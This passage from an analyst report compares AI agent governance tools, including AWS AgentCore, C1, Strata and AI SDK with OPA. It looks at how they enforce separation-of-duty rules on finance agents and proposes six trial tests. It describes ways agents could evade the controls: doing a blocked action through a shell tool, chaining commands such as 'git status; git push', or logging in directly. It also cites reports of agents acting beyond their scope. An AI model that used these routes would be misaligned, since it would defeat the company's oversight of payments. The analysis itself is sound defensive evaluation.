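Microsoft gives conflicting descriptions of the audit log. According to its April 2026 announcement, the log records the outcome of each execution, but the list of limitations describes it as a record of attempts that doesn't verify whether an action succeeded. An auditor should rely on the second description and take outcomes from the finance system.

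*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* points out that the toolkit runs inside the agent's Python program rather than in the operating system, so it has the same weaknesses as a hook.

### AI SDK with OPA

AI SDK passes each Rego policy the full history of the current run, including earlier tool calls, so a rule can refuse a second irreversible action in the same run. The history doesn't carry over to a new run, so the company has to load facts needed across runs into OPA or let the policy look them up. If the policy had a list of an invoice's authors and approvers, the Rego versions of R1 and R3 would work almost unchanged.

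The package can send every decision to a log, but by default the tool runs without waiting for the log write to succeed. If enforcement has to wait for the record, the documentation suggests writing it inside the approval function. A developer could also lock the invoice or write a reservation there, so the table lists a combined check and record as possible with custom code.

AI SDK's check runs only when the model calls a tool directly, so an agent can get around a rule on one action by performing that action through a shell tool. The suggested fix is to translate the shell command into the action it performs and apply the same rule to that action.

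The documentation's example splits commands at spaces, so it would treat `git status; git push` as one `git` command whose first argument is `status;`. A rule that blocks `push` only as the first argument would miss the second command, and the package allows unmatched calls by default. AI SDK advises developers to deny any command they can't reduce to a single clear action.

### Strata and C1

Strata's policies can read the caller's token, the tool's name and its arguments. The documented input contains no record of earlier actions, and a policy returns only a decision on whether to allow the call. This is enough to enforce a static rule based on a role in the token. If both agents' tokens name Dana as the subject, a policy can match both agents to her, but that input doesn't show who entered invoice 4711.

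C1's gateway can block a call, hold it until a person approves, or remove sensitive fields from the result. Buis explains in *Introducing Agent Runtime Governance* that C1 scores calls for access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. This scoring targets attacks by outsiders. When Dana enters an invoice through A1 and approves it through A2, there may be no hostile text and no data leaving the company, so the score could be low.

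A C1 policy can also target a specific tool, so a company could hold every call to `approve_invoice` until a person approves it. The announcement doesn't describe a check that this person isn't the maker. C1 links each agent to an accountable owner, but when one person owns agents that several colleagues use, R1 requires the user's identity instead of the owner's.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

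Almost all the public evidence about these products comes from the companies that make or sell them. Kanno's hands-on test of AgentCore in late 2025 was independent, but it covered a refund limit, not separation of duty. In its own benchmark, Microsoft measured under 0.1 ms to evaluate a policy, and it expects 5 to 50 ms for each governed exchange between agents on different machines.

The toolkit also includes 992 conformance tests that check the software against ten written specifications. They can reveal bugs, but they can't show that a company's version of R1 covers every approval. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, advises companies to pin the exact version they use and budget for changes even in minor releases. It predicts that deciding who owns the policy files will cost most teams more than the engine does.

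In June 2026, AWS added AgentCore to its SOC reports, in which outside auditors examine a service provider's controls. Temporal policies arrived two months later, so a company's auditor should check whether the report's period and scope include them. Either way, the report wouldn't cover the company's own rules.

Adoption is even harder to judge. AWS's launch announcement lists thirteen Regions but gives no number of customers. NHIMG, a group that publishes on the identities of software and AI agents, reports that 80% of organizations say their agents have acted beyond their intended scope. It treats this as a strong sign that agents are already abusing or misusing approval powers, but the figure doesn't support that conclusion, because an agent can exceed its scope in many ways that don't involve approvals. NHIMG describes how an agent that both creates and approves an item would defeat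 the control, but names no company where this happened.

With so little outside evidence, a buyer should run a trial before relying on any of these products. The table shows what AWS's documentation predicts for AgentCore if the company uses only temporal policies, with a `forbid` for R1 and a count of two approvals for R3:

| Trial | Correct result | Predicted result on AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
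| A1 enters an invoice, and A2 approves it in the same session | Approval refused | Approval refused |
| A2 approves the invoice two days later | Approval refused | Approval allowed |
| Lee approves an invoice that Dana entered | Approval allowed | Approval allowed |
| Lee and Omar approve, and A1 releases the payment | Payment allowed | Payment refused, because Dana's history contains neither approval |
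| A1 edits an invoice while A2 approves it in another session | At least one call refused | Both calls allowed |
| A1 approves an invoice with a direct login to the finance system | Approval refused | No check by AgentCore |

A vendor's demonstration may include only the first and third trials, which AgentCore passes. The company should run all six on a test copy of the finance system, and check the invoices themselves as well as the product's log. It should repeat the trials after every upgrade.
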